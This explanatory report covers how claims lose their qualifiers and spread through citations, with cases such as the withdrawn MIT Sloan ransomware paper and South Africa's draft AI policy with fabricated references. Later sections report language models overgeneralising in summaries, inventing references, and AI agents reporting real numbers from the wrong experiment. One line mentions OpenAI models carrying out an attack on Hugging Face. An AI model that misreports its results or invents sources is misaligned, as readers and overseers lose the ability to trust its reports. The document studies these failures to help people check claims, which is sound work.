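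Opponents of a measure can also use gaps as a reason to wait, since every field always has open questions. Murad and colleagues stress that there can be enough information to make a decision even when there is too little evidence about an effect. In one of their examples, a panel had too little evidence to tell whether routine lung tests help people with sickle cell disease who have no symptoms. It still recommended against the tests because of their cost and inconvenience, especially for children.

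Asking for more research can also cause harm. Robinson cites an analysis of about 2,000 redundant trials of statins in heart patients in mainland China. Around 90,000 patients received a placebo, and they suffered more than 4,000 unnecessary medical events, including over 500 deaths.

A simple calculation can show whether a gap is serious enough to justify waiting. Suppose one in 1,000 chats contains a request for malware, and the model refuses 97% of such requests in tests. Usable malware should then result from about three chats in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.03). Nobody has measured the refusal rate in ordinary use, so this is a gap. Whether it matters depends on the claim:

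| Claim | Refusal rate needed in ordinary use | Effect of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 chat in 10,000 produces malware | Above 90% | The claim survives a fall of up to 7 points from the test result |
| Fewer than 1 chat in 30,000 produces malware | Above 96.7% | Almost any fall makes the claim false |

If similar models have never lost more than a few points outside tests, the developer could reasonably publish the weaker claim now and state the gap beside it. It should hold back the stronger claim until it has the measurement. If the developer had written only "We need more data on refusals", readers could not have told that the gap affects the two claims differently.

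The statement should also specify what happens while the gap remains open, because people can cite the same missing evidence to justify opposite actions. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the danger threshold for weapons-related abilities, but the company couldn't rule out that further tests would. OpenAI also activated extra safeguards for GPT-5's thinking model and ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence of danger. Someone who opposed those safeguards could have cited the same uncertainty. The decisions depended on which mistake the companies judged to be worse, and a gap statement should include that judgment.

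None of this stops a dishonest writer from listing only harmless gaps, or from demanding evidence that nobody can obtain. For example, a trial in which real terrorists try to build weapons with and without AI would settle a great deal, but no one will ever run it. When evidence can't be obtained, the writer should say so, name the best substitute and explain how to decide without that evidence. Outsiders can also look for gaps the writer left out, starting with unstated premises that the main conclusion depends on.

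## Tracing how unsupported claims spread through summaries

A study's limits often disappear when others summarise it. Suppose a developer tests its model and reports that it refused 97% of 400 English-language requests for malware. A journalist writes that the model refuses 97% of requests for malware. A consultant shortens this to "blocks almost all malware", and an official cites the consultant in a paper that treats malware as a solved problem. Each names a source and changes only a few words, but nobody has tested the official's claim.

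### How claims change in the retelling

Several things can go wrong in such a chain, often together.

| Mechanism | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Copied citation | A writer takes a reference from someone else's list without opening the source | An official cites a system card she knows only from a news story |
| Lost qualifier | A limit on the finding drops out | "In English" disappears |
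| Hypothesis restated as a finding | "May" becomes "does" | "Filters might deter attackers" becomes "filters deter attackers" |
| Selective citation | A writer cites only the studies on one side | A report cites three trials in which a filter worked and omits two in which it failed |
| Repetition mistaken for confirmation | Readers count many copies of one source as many sources | Twelve articles repeat the same survey |

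Small losses add up. If each writer keeps a qualifier 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it survives five retellings is:

*0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59*

A claim with three such qualifiers would keep all of them through five retellings only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵).

Real retellings aren't independent. If a press office drops "in English", every journalist who works from the press release loses it too, and 30 stories then repeat the same error. But a writer who goes back to the original can restore the qualifier, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

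*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful case from medicine. A short letter from the 1980s reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients, although much opioid addiction occurs at home.

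### Copied citations

Misprints can reveal copied citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, studied misprints in citations of a 1973 physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of these misprints were different, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to make the same typing error by chance, so nearly all of those 78 citations must have come from someone else's reference list.

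At least 151 of the 196 citations repeated an earlier misprint. If the authors of the other 45 all used a reliable source, the share who did so is:

*45/196 ≈ 0.23*

Some of the 45 probably made a new mistake while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this. It gave estimates of 17% and 22%, and they concluded that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

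The study's definition of a "reader" generously includes anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database when writing the reference. The study therefore measures where people got their references, and it can't show how many read the paper through. For example, someone could read the whole paper and still copy the reference from a convenient list.

Simkin and Roychowdhury examined twelve well-known papers in a follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, and estimated that people copy about 70–90% of scientific citations. The simple ratio ranged from 12% to 58% across the papers. They conceded that copying a citation doesn't strictly prove that someone hasn't read the paper. They checked 88 of the misprints against the original articles and found that 16 were errors in the citation database. Only well-known papers collect enough misprints for this method, so the result may not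 hold for obscure ones.

Even people who study citation checking restate these findings loosely. Fang and colleagues write that 80% of authors did not read the full text of the papers they cited, although neither study measured this. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), which presents a program for checking citations, attributes the 70–90% figure to the first study and omits the caveat about reading.

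### How often citations misstate their sources

The best estimates come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared 32,074 quotations with their sources. A "quotation" here means any statement that an author attributes to a source, including paraphrases. They found that 16.9% of quotations had an error (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%), and 8.0% had a major error, which usually means that the source didn't support the statement at all.

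In one major error, an author supported a claim about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, with a source that never mentioned the condition. In a minor one, an author referred to "42 patients" when the cited study covered 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a result instead of the work that first reported it, which happened in 5.3% of quotations.

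The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, gave a rate of 25.4%. But many studies report only how many references they checked, and authors often cite one reference several times. The newer analysis estimates the missing number of quotations, which makes the denominator larger. When Baethge and Jergas applied that method to the older studies, the rate was 17.0%. A writer who cited the drop from 25.4% to the newer analysis's 16.9% as progress would be mistaking a change in counting method for an improvement in accuracy.

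The results of individual studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. A journal's prestige was a poor predictor of its accuracy. There is less evidence outside medicine, but *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting inaccurate citations, describes a study of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all. The rate in AI safety documents could be higher or lower than in either field.

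Peer review catches only some of these errors. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 computer science reviewers, who said they checked citations selectively and gave the task low priority. The researchers also read the reviewing guidelines of six leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction and found that none explained how to check whether a citation supports its sentence.

### How a field can come to believe a weak claim

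A belief that a whole field has built up by citing itself is harder to correct than an error in a single citation. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind one such belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

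Greenberg searched PubMed, a medical database, for every English-language paper on the subject. He found 242 that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

Ten papers had tested the claim directly. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this original data. Authors ignored critical results even from the laboratory that had produced the supportive ones, so the bias was against the findings rather than the people who reported them.

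Review articles then multiplied the apparent support for the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Suppose two reviews cite the same experiment, and five later papers each cite both reviews. Ten paths lead from the later papers back to one experiment. In the network Greenberg studied, 220,553 paths supported the claim and 28 were critical. Four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data, lay on 95% of all paths.

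Some citations also changed what their sources had reported. One study found none of the protein in three of five patients and a little in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirmation of the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. A related idea, that the protein builds up before other damage appears, started as a hypothesis. Later authors restated it as fact, citing papers that had only proposed it. Of the 37 citations for this idea, nine were what Greenberg calls dead-end citations, because they led to papers that didn't mention the timing.

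The same habits appeared in applications for public research money. Greenberg requested 27 funded grant proposals and received nine, eight of which had biased or invented support for the claim.

When he simulated a network in which authors also cited the critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones. This suggests that the claim's authority came more from selective citation than from the data. He didn't test whether the claim is true, and one network can't show how common the problem is. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence on removing tumours that have spread to the lungs, describes a similar pattern. Follow-up studies cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation works had only two citations in the review's citation network.

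### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

#### What the paper counted

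The body of the paper makes a narrower claim than its title. Of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2024, it attributes 2,272 (80.83%) to groups that use AI. That total includes every attack by such a group, whether or not the attack involved AI. If a group with 815 attacks had used a chatbot to write one email, all 815 would be included.

The total also covers only ten ransomware groups. A table later in the paper lists them, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the ten account for the 2,272, so the percentage is those eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. The same table describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

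The evidence that these groups used AI is also thin. For four of the eight, which made 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%), the paper cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, none of the advisories mentions AI, so they are what Greenberg calls dead-end citations. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. The paper uses this forecast to classify attacks from 2024. For its wider table of 29 groups, the paper also cites a Microsoft blog post and a public list on GitHub. Even good evidence that a group uses AI wouldn't show that it used AI in a particular attack.

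#### From the paper to the press

The paper's summary had already exaggerated the claim before anyone outside the project repeated it, by describing attacks by groups that use AI as attacks driven by AI. MIT Sloan then publicised the work in its own article. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, quoting the news site The Register, gives that article's title as "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

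The trade press followed in September 2025. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said the figure came from comprehensive, real-world data. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* gave the remaining share instead and predicted that it would shrink. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) presented the 80% figure as a measure of how often attackers use AI. Yeo & Yeo, an accounting and advisory firm, made the broadest claim in *80% of Malware Is Powered by AI*, which extended the figure from ransomware to malware in general.

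| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the paper | 80.83% of events "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" | Nothing yet |
| The paper's summary | "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" | A trait of the group becomes the cause of each attack |
| MIT Sloan's article | 80% of attacks "now use" AI | The year 2024 drops out |
| Sivesind | 2,272 attacks "powered by artificial intelligence" | The reader gets an assurance about the data in place of the method |
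| TechRadar | "Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI" | Attacks by two groups the paper left out of its count become attacks without AI |
| Security Boulevard | Attackers used AI "80.8% of the time" | A share of attacks becomes a rate of use |
| Yeo & Yeo | "80% of Malware" | Ransomware becomes all malware |

All these texts credit MIT Sloan, and none cites independent evidence for the figure. A reader who searched for confirmation would have found more repetitions of the claim. CISO Platform carried the same post as Security Boulevard, and Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* copied Sivesind's story nearly word for word. The claim also appeared in Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* and in Çelebi's (2025) Dataconomy article, *MIT Sloan*. *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial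 intelligence*, a post on the personal blog Notaspampeanas, restated MIT Sloan's article. In total, ten texts, including MIT Sloan's article, repeated the claim from one paper.

An error in the paper spread like the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied. One table attributes 189 attacks to the group ALPHV and 155 to BlackBasta, but the paragraph above it and a later table reverse these numbers. Sivesind also attributes 189 attacks to ALPHV. That number must have come from the faulty table, and nobody compared it with the rest of the paper.

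None of the ten is an official document. A government paper could still have repeated the figure, perhaps without naming MIT, so anyone who finds "80%" in one should trace it before relying on it.

#### The withdrawal and the copies that remain

In late October 2025, security researchers publicly attacked the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said that he monitors many of the groups and knew the claims about them were untrue. He also pointed out that it described Emotet as driven by AI, though he said that malware had disappeared years earlier. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was being updated. Techzine reported that the school also gave its own article a more neutral title. Critics saw a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on a board at Safe Security, which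 funded the collaboration.

Siegel said the paper's main points were that attackers are using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. If nobody can yet measure how much attackers use AI, a figure for it with two decimal places needs strong justification.

The critics' evidence varies in strength too. Anyone with the paper and the advisories can check the arithmetic and the dead-end citations, but Beaumont's knowledge of the groups comes from his own monitoring. TechRadar and Techzine also mentioned that Google's AI search summary contradicted the figure. This adds no evidence, because the summary may only repeat what the critics had written.

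The correction reached fewer places than the claim. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* points out that the same TechRadar reporter wrote both the original story and the one about the withdrawal. The withdrawal story said that several outlets had cited the paper but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and the original story had no update. Sivesind's story still had no correction in July 2026, and the claim was still up on Dataconomy in June and on Cyber Security News in August.

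Nobody can work out from the withdrawn paper how much AI contributes to ransomware, and its bad estimate of 80% doesn't mean the true figure is low. Beaumont wrote that AI-generated ransomware was "not a thing", but he was describing 2025, and OpenAI's models carried out a real attack on Hugging Face the following July.

### The IPCC's 2035 glacier error

Unsupported claims can get through even an elaborate review process. In 2007, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. The article was based on an interview with a glaciologist, and no published study supported the date.

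Cogley and three other glaciologists traced the error in a letter to *Science* in 2010. They also found a 1996 report estimating that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC had printed the same two areas, but applied them to the Himalayas and gave the year as 2035. A plausibility check could have caught the mistake without any tracing. To vanish by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice about 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999.

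Both claims gained credibility from an institution's name, and the people who repeated either number could have found its weakness by opening the cited source. The institutions responded differently. In January 2010 the IPCC publicly acknowledged that it had applied its own procedures poorly. An outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, later found that reviewers had questioned the passage before publication and that the authors hadn't dealt with their comments properly.

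The IPCC then tightened its rules. Authors who use a source from outside the scientific journals must assess its quality and file a copy for reviewers. Magazines and newspapers are generally not valid sources for scientific findings, and blogs are not acceptable. Review editors must make sure that authors respond to substantive comments, and the IPCC has a formal procedure for correcting errors after publication. A think tank or ministry could adopt most of these rules with little effort. If the cited page had been filed beside each claim, reviewers would have seen within minutes that the WWF report relied on a magazine.

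### Summaries written by AI

Language models now write many summaries, and they lose qualifiers too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for claims broader than the source supported, such as "the treatment is effective" when it had worked in one group of patients. Three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem.

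The researchers also compared the models' summaries with human-written summaries of the same research. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models. Odds are different from probabilities, so it is wrong to repeat this as "nearly five times more likely", as people often do. If people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 55%, which is less than three times as often.

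Those models are more than a year old. There is some evidence on later ones, but it concerns editing, not summarizing. Samsonau reports that Laban and colleagues (2026) had models make a chain of edits to long documents, and that even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, and compounded from one round to the next. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better at both tasks.

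A writer who uses AI for summaries can reduce the risk by first listing the study's qualifiers: who or what the researchers tested, when, under which conditions, and how sure they were. The writer can then quickly check that the summary includes each one. This won't reveal references that the model invented, which need a separate check.

### How to trace a claim

Tracing means following a claim back through its citations and comparing the wording at each step.

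1. **Copy the claim exactly** and mark the parts that could change, such as the number, the date, the group it covers and the verb. "Uses", "is linked to" and "is driven by" are three different claims.
2. **Open the cited source and find the passage.** Write its wording beside the claim and note anything that someone added or dropped. If the source is a long report with no page number, search it for the number and the key terms.
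3. **Repeat the step** with whatever that passage cites.
4. **Split the claim if its parts have different origins.** In the ransomware paper, the number of attacks and the groups' use of AI came from different places.
5. **Group the copies.** Texts that share a source, a distinctive phrase or a mistake count once.
6. **Search for criticism, corrections and contrary studies.** Following citations backwards can't reveal a later withdrawal or a study that everyone ignored.
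7. **Rewrite the claim** so that it goes no further than the source, and cite that source directly.

The search is complete when it reaches the document in which the people who made an observation explain how they made it. Readers may be tempted to stop sooner, at the first impressive name, but one who stopped at MIT Sloan would have accepted the 80%. Many citation trails end before reaching such a document.

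| Where the trail ends | What to do |
|---|---|
| The people who made the observation explain their method | Stop tracing, cite them and judge the evidence |
| A source makes the claim with no data or citation | Treat the claim as unsupported |
| The cited source doesn't contain the claim | Go back a step and try any other citation there; if none leads further, treat the claim as unsupported |
| The source exists but you can't get it | Ask its author, and call the claim unchecked until you have read it |
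| The sources cite each other in a circle | Treat the claim as unsupported, however many there are |

Tracing a claim back through its citations often fails to find its origin. One study mapped the citations behind claims about how many physicians die by suicide. According to a reviewer's comments in *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*, the researchers couldn't identify any primary source. Every trail ended in a claim with no further citation, a source that didn't appear to make the claim, or a source they couldn't access.

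A claim is unsupported if its citations don't lead to evidence, but it may still be true. The writer can look for other evidence, drop the claim, or report it as someone's opinion if the opinion itself matters. Adding "reportedly" isn't enough, because the next writer may leave that word out.

Applying the procedure to the ransomware claim takes three steps, starting from Yeo & Yeo. The firm credits MIT Sloan, whose article relies on the working paper, and the paper cites the CISA advisories for most of the attacks. The advisories are the last source in the chain for the groups' use of AI, and they don't mention it. The further claim that AI played a part in each attack has no source, because the paper counted groups and never examined individual attacks for signs of AI. A writer who wants to warn officials about AI and ransomware should leave out the 80% figure and look for records from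 investigators who examined particular attacks.

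## Checking references in documents drafted with AI

Readers can trace a claim to its source only if the source exists. A *fabricated reference* is a citation of a work that doesn't exist, and a language model can write one faster than anyone can look it up. A *misattribution* is a citation of a real source for a claim that isn't in it.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published a draft national AI policy that the Cabinet had approved on 25 March. According to the news site TechCentral, the 86-page document proposed seven new institutions, including an AI safety institute and an ethics board, and ended with a list of 67 references. The public had until 10 June to comment.

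Article One, a group that promotes public participation in government, asked the minister for more time. Days later, someone told its director, Tyronne McCrindle, that one journal in the list didn't exist. He looked more closely and identified six sources that seemed fabricated, as he recounts in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*. He wrote to the minister about them on Friday 24 April.

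News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) made the problem public the next day. News24's reporters had gone through the whole reference list and asked journal editors about some of the articles. The communications department replied that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" and said these did not affect the policy's substance.

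Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said the most plausible explanation was that the document included AI-generated citations nobody had verified. SAnews, the government's news service, reported his statement in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

#### Who found them, and how many there were

Accounts of the case give different totals for the invented citations. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported that the researcher Damien Charlotin had flagged at least four with software he built for the purpose. Article One listed six. News24 wrote that at least six were fictitious but named only five. These are all minimum counts, so they don't contradict each other. MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) printed Article One's list, which shares four entries with News24's. Together,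 the two lists contain seven different references.

| Journal cited | Subject of the supposed article | Named by | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Policy Journal* | Regulating AI | Both | No sign that the journal exists |
| *South African Journal of Philosophy* | Legal frameworks | Both | The managing editor said the journal never published it |
| *AI & Society* | Ethics in emerging economies | Both | The editor-in-chief couldn't locate it |
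| *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* | Social justice | Both | The managing editor said the journal never published it |
| *Journal of African Law* | Digital rights | News24 | The cited issue doesn't contain it |
| *African Journal of Public Affairs* | Accountability and transparency | Article One | Article One reported that it doesn't exist |
| *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development* | Trust and fairness | Article One | Article One reported that it doesn't exist |

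"At least six of 67" is therefore safe, and seven is better supported than four. Nobody has published a full check of the list, and News24 said it couldn't establish the exact number.

Article One's letter is the earliest dated warning, and News24 was the first to bring the problem to wide attention. McCrindle doesn't name the person who told him about the first fake journal, and it is unclear whether Charlotin found his four before or after that.

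#### What followed

The department suspended two officials as a precaution, which isn't a finding of guilt. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that the two had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that she also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair pressed her, she didn't confirm that the fictitious references had come from that document.

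The Chilean explanation fits poorly with the references. Six of the seven titles mention South Africa and the seventh mentions Africa, which would be odd in a Chilean reading list. An AI tool could have invented them while adapting the Chilean text, but no public evidence shows that it did.

South Africa did not formally withdraw its draft AI policy until 12 June, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026). A panel of seven unpaid experts now reviews the evidence and references for a new draft, which officials will write. In May, the department planned to publish that draft in January 2027. By late October, it didn't expect even the Cabinet's first approval before March, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. The fabricated references have contributed to a delay of almost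 a year, possibly more.

The department and its minister disagreed about whether the references affected the policy's substance, and neither published an analysis. Someone could settle this by looking for a real source to support each statement that relied on a fabricated one. Real sources probably exist for some of the statements, but readers can't tell which until someone checks.

South Africa's science academy, ASSAf (2026), responded by calling for disclosure of AI use, a record of the sources behind each policy, and independent expert review. Disclosure would have given reviewers a reason to look harder, but it wouldn't have removed the fabricated sources, so someone has to open the sources too. Malatsi accepted at the hearing that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists a news report that another department,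 Home Affairs, had also suspended two officials over AI-generated sources.

### Other official documents

Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, described the South African case as the first time a government had withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations. It also listed earlier cases, in which the publishers corrected their documents or admitted the errors.

| Document | What was wrong | Response |
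|---|---|---|
| White House report on children's health, May 2025 | Studies that don't exist, wrong authors and journals, and wrong conclusions from real studies | The press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours |
| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | Academics alleged fake references and invented quotations | Deloitte confirmed errors from AI tools, corrected the report and gave a partial refund |
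| Deloitte's 526-page health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador | Fake citations | Deloitte corrected it, and the province now requires bidders to disclose AI use |
| Two threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | In one, 26 of 492 footnotes (5%) were incorrect | ENISA admitted that the reports contained AI-invented sources |

The White House report contained both fabricated references and misattributions. A writer can quickly replace a reference to a non-existent study, but one who has drawn the wrong conclusion from a real study may have to change the argument, and a correction issued within hours leaves little time to do that.

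The evidence that AI caused the errors varies too. Deloitte admitted it in Australia. In the White House report, the *Washington Post* found some web addresses containing "oaicite", a string that many people treat as a trace of ChatGPT. A checker doesn't need to settle the cause, because a reference to a work that doesn't exist is unusable whether a person or an AI invented it.

### How common fabricated references are

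In the first of three studies in *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to generate references in 40 areas of computer science. The models produced 375,440 references, and the share they invented ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. Invented references look authentic because models assemble them from likely author names, titles and journals.

The second study examined 56,381 papers published at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025, containing 2.2 million citations. The researchers' software searched for each cited title in publication databases and then on the web, and flagged 2,530 citations because the closest title it found was too different. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid.

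About 0.03% of citations were invalid, and 1.07% of papers had at least one. The share of such papers rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the earlier figure includes papers from before ChatGPT, so people must have produced some of the invalid citations without it.

In the third study, a survey with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. A fabricated reference can therefore get through review without the author or the reviewer looking it up.

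Some medical papers also contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* puts the share of affected papers in a large medical database at about 0.4%.

#### An audit that found mostly its own mistakes

Much higher figures have also circulated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) audited 50 survey papers on language models. Its original version reported that 17.0% of citations couldn't be matched to a publication, which İlter took as evidence that AI-invented details were endemic. When he audited the same papers again, he found that his own software had produced nearly all of the 17%.

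The original software read references from PDF files. Its rule for recognising a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, often captured extra text after the identifier, so lookups of real papers failed. The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter reported two further errors: statistics for individual papers that nobody could reproduce, and a study period stated as 16 months that was really four and a half.

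For the re-audit, he took the references from the papers' source files and checked 9,281 of them against four databases. He searched again for anything unresolved, compared the authors, and judged the remaining cases by hand. He never counted a failed search as proof that a work didn't exist.

| | Original audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the references came from | PDF text | The papers' source files |
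| What a failed search meant | A "phantom" citation | A reason to search again |
| Headline result | 17.0% unresolved | 0.14% fabricated (13 of 9,012 checkable references) |
| 95% confidence interval | Not applicable | 0.08–0.25% |

None of the 939 citations that the original audit flagged as phantoms was fabricated. Nine of the 13 citations that were fabricated were in papers from which the original software had extracted nothing, so the audit missed them.

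Eleven of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers. Someone who finds one fabricated reference in a document should therefore check all the others, because the same author probably produced them the same way.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, and their reports have a different problem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 follow-ups on research integrity, and commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication. The benchmark's creators had released the agents' working files, so the researchers could look for where each number came from.

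Researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After removing settings and extraction errors, they had 211 reported results, of which 158 matched the experiment that the agent described. Of the 53 that didn't, 47 were real values from the wrong place, and only 6 were missing from the files. Those 6 weren't necessarily invented, since an agent might have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from earlier research.

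The 47 included the following:

- An agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value belonged to the baseline method.
- Another gave a standard deviation from a different run as the error of its proposed model.
- A third reported that a technique multiplied the number of operations by 1.57. The value came from a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

The sample overrepresented results that were easy to trace. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. The exact share is uncertain because it comes from one benchmark and relies on human judgement. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% of the labels matched, though two annotators agreed on 94% of 48 other numbers.

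A system card drafted with AI could contain the same error. Suppose a developer's test log shows that last year's model refused 97% of malware requests and the new one refused 91%. If the drafting tool puts 97% in the new model's row, a search of the log for "97%" will still find a match. In the benchmark, this kind of search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker therefore has to find out which model, test and run the number describes.

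### Four checks, in order

Each check below generally takes more time than the previous one, and a failure at one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Does the work exist?** Follow the DOI or search for the exact title. If that fails, look at the contents of the cited journal issue and then ask the editor, as News24 did. A failed search isn't proof of fabrication, especially for books, official submissions and internal reports, which many databases leave out. Mark the source "not found" and ask the author for a copy.
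2. **Do the details match?** Compare the authors, title, year, publication and version with the record. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications were hybrids that combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or publication. Two even had the real work's correct identifier, so a checker who only confirmed that the link worked would have passed them.
3. **Does the passage say this?** Find the sentence or table cell. For a number, identify the group, the measure and the date.
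4. **Does it support the claim?** Ask whether the document's statement goes further than the passage.

Suppose a ministry writes, "AI tools invent 95% of the references they produce", and cites Xu and colleagues. The paper exists, the ministry has its authors and title right, and it contains the figure of 94.93%. But that is the rate for the worst of 13 models on one task in one field, so the sentence fails the fourth check. The ministry could write that the rates ranged from 14% to 95% across the models tested.

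The second check catches a different error, such as citing İlter for a phantom rate of 17%. The author and title would be correct, and the number was in the original version, but İlter has since retracted the finding. A writer who copies the citation may never see the correction, so the writer has to look for a newer version and specify in the reference which version is cited.

### What software does well now

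Software can do much of the first check, but its value falls as the task becomes more about meaning.

| Check | Recent result | How to use the software |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Xu and colleagues' tool reduced 2.2 million citations to 2,530 for people to examine, of which 29% were invalid | Let it clear most references and check every alarm by hand |
| Details | Automatic comparison of authors flagged only 2 of the 9 hybrids in İlter's re-audit | Compare the details yourself for important references |
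| Passage | For numbers, a rule-based program approved 85 results, and 78 of them (92%) were correct | Accept its approvals as strong evidence, and examine the rest |
| Support | AI tools still can't do this reliably | Ask AI for possible problems, but let a person decide |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program for checking numbers finds every place where a value appears in the files and compares the surrounding words with those around the number in the paper. It then repeats the search with slightly different values, such as 0.4573 instead of 0.4583. If a wrong value fits as well as the reported one, the program withholds approval.

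Because of this caution, it misses many sound results. It approved about half of the correct numbers in the sample, or roughly a third after adjustment for how the researchers chose them. Most of the numbers it didn't approve were traceable, so a reader who took "not approved" to mean "false" would usually be wrong.

The researchers gave the same evidence to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95% of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. All 19 were real values from the wrong place. The two methods worked best together. In a part of the sample that the researchers hadn't used to adjust the program, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods approved were correct. Numbers that only the AI model approved were correct 80% of the time, which can help people decide what to check next but is too low for them to skip the check.

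These results come from papers whose complete working files were available. Readers of a published system card usually have only the card, so they could not use either method to check its numbers against the developer's logs. An assessor with access to the logs could use both.

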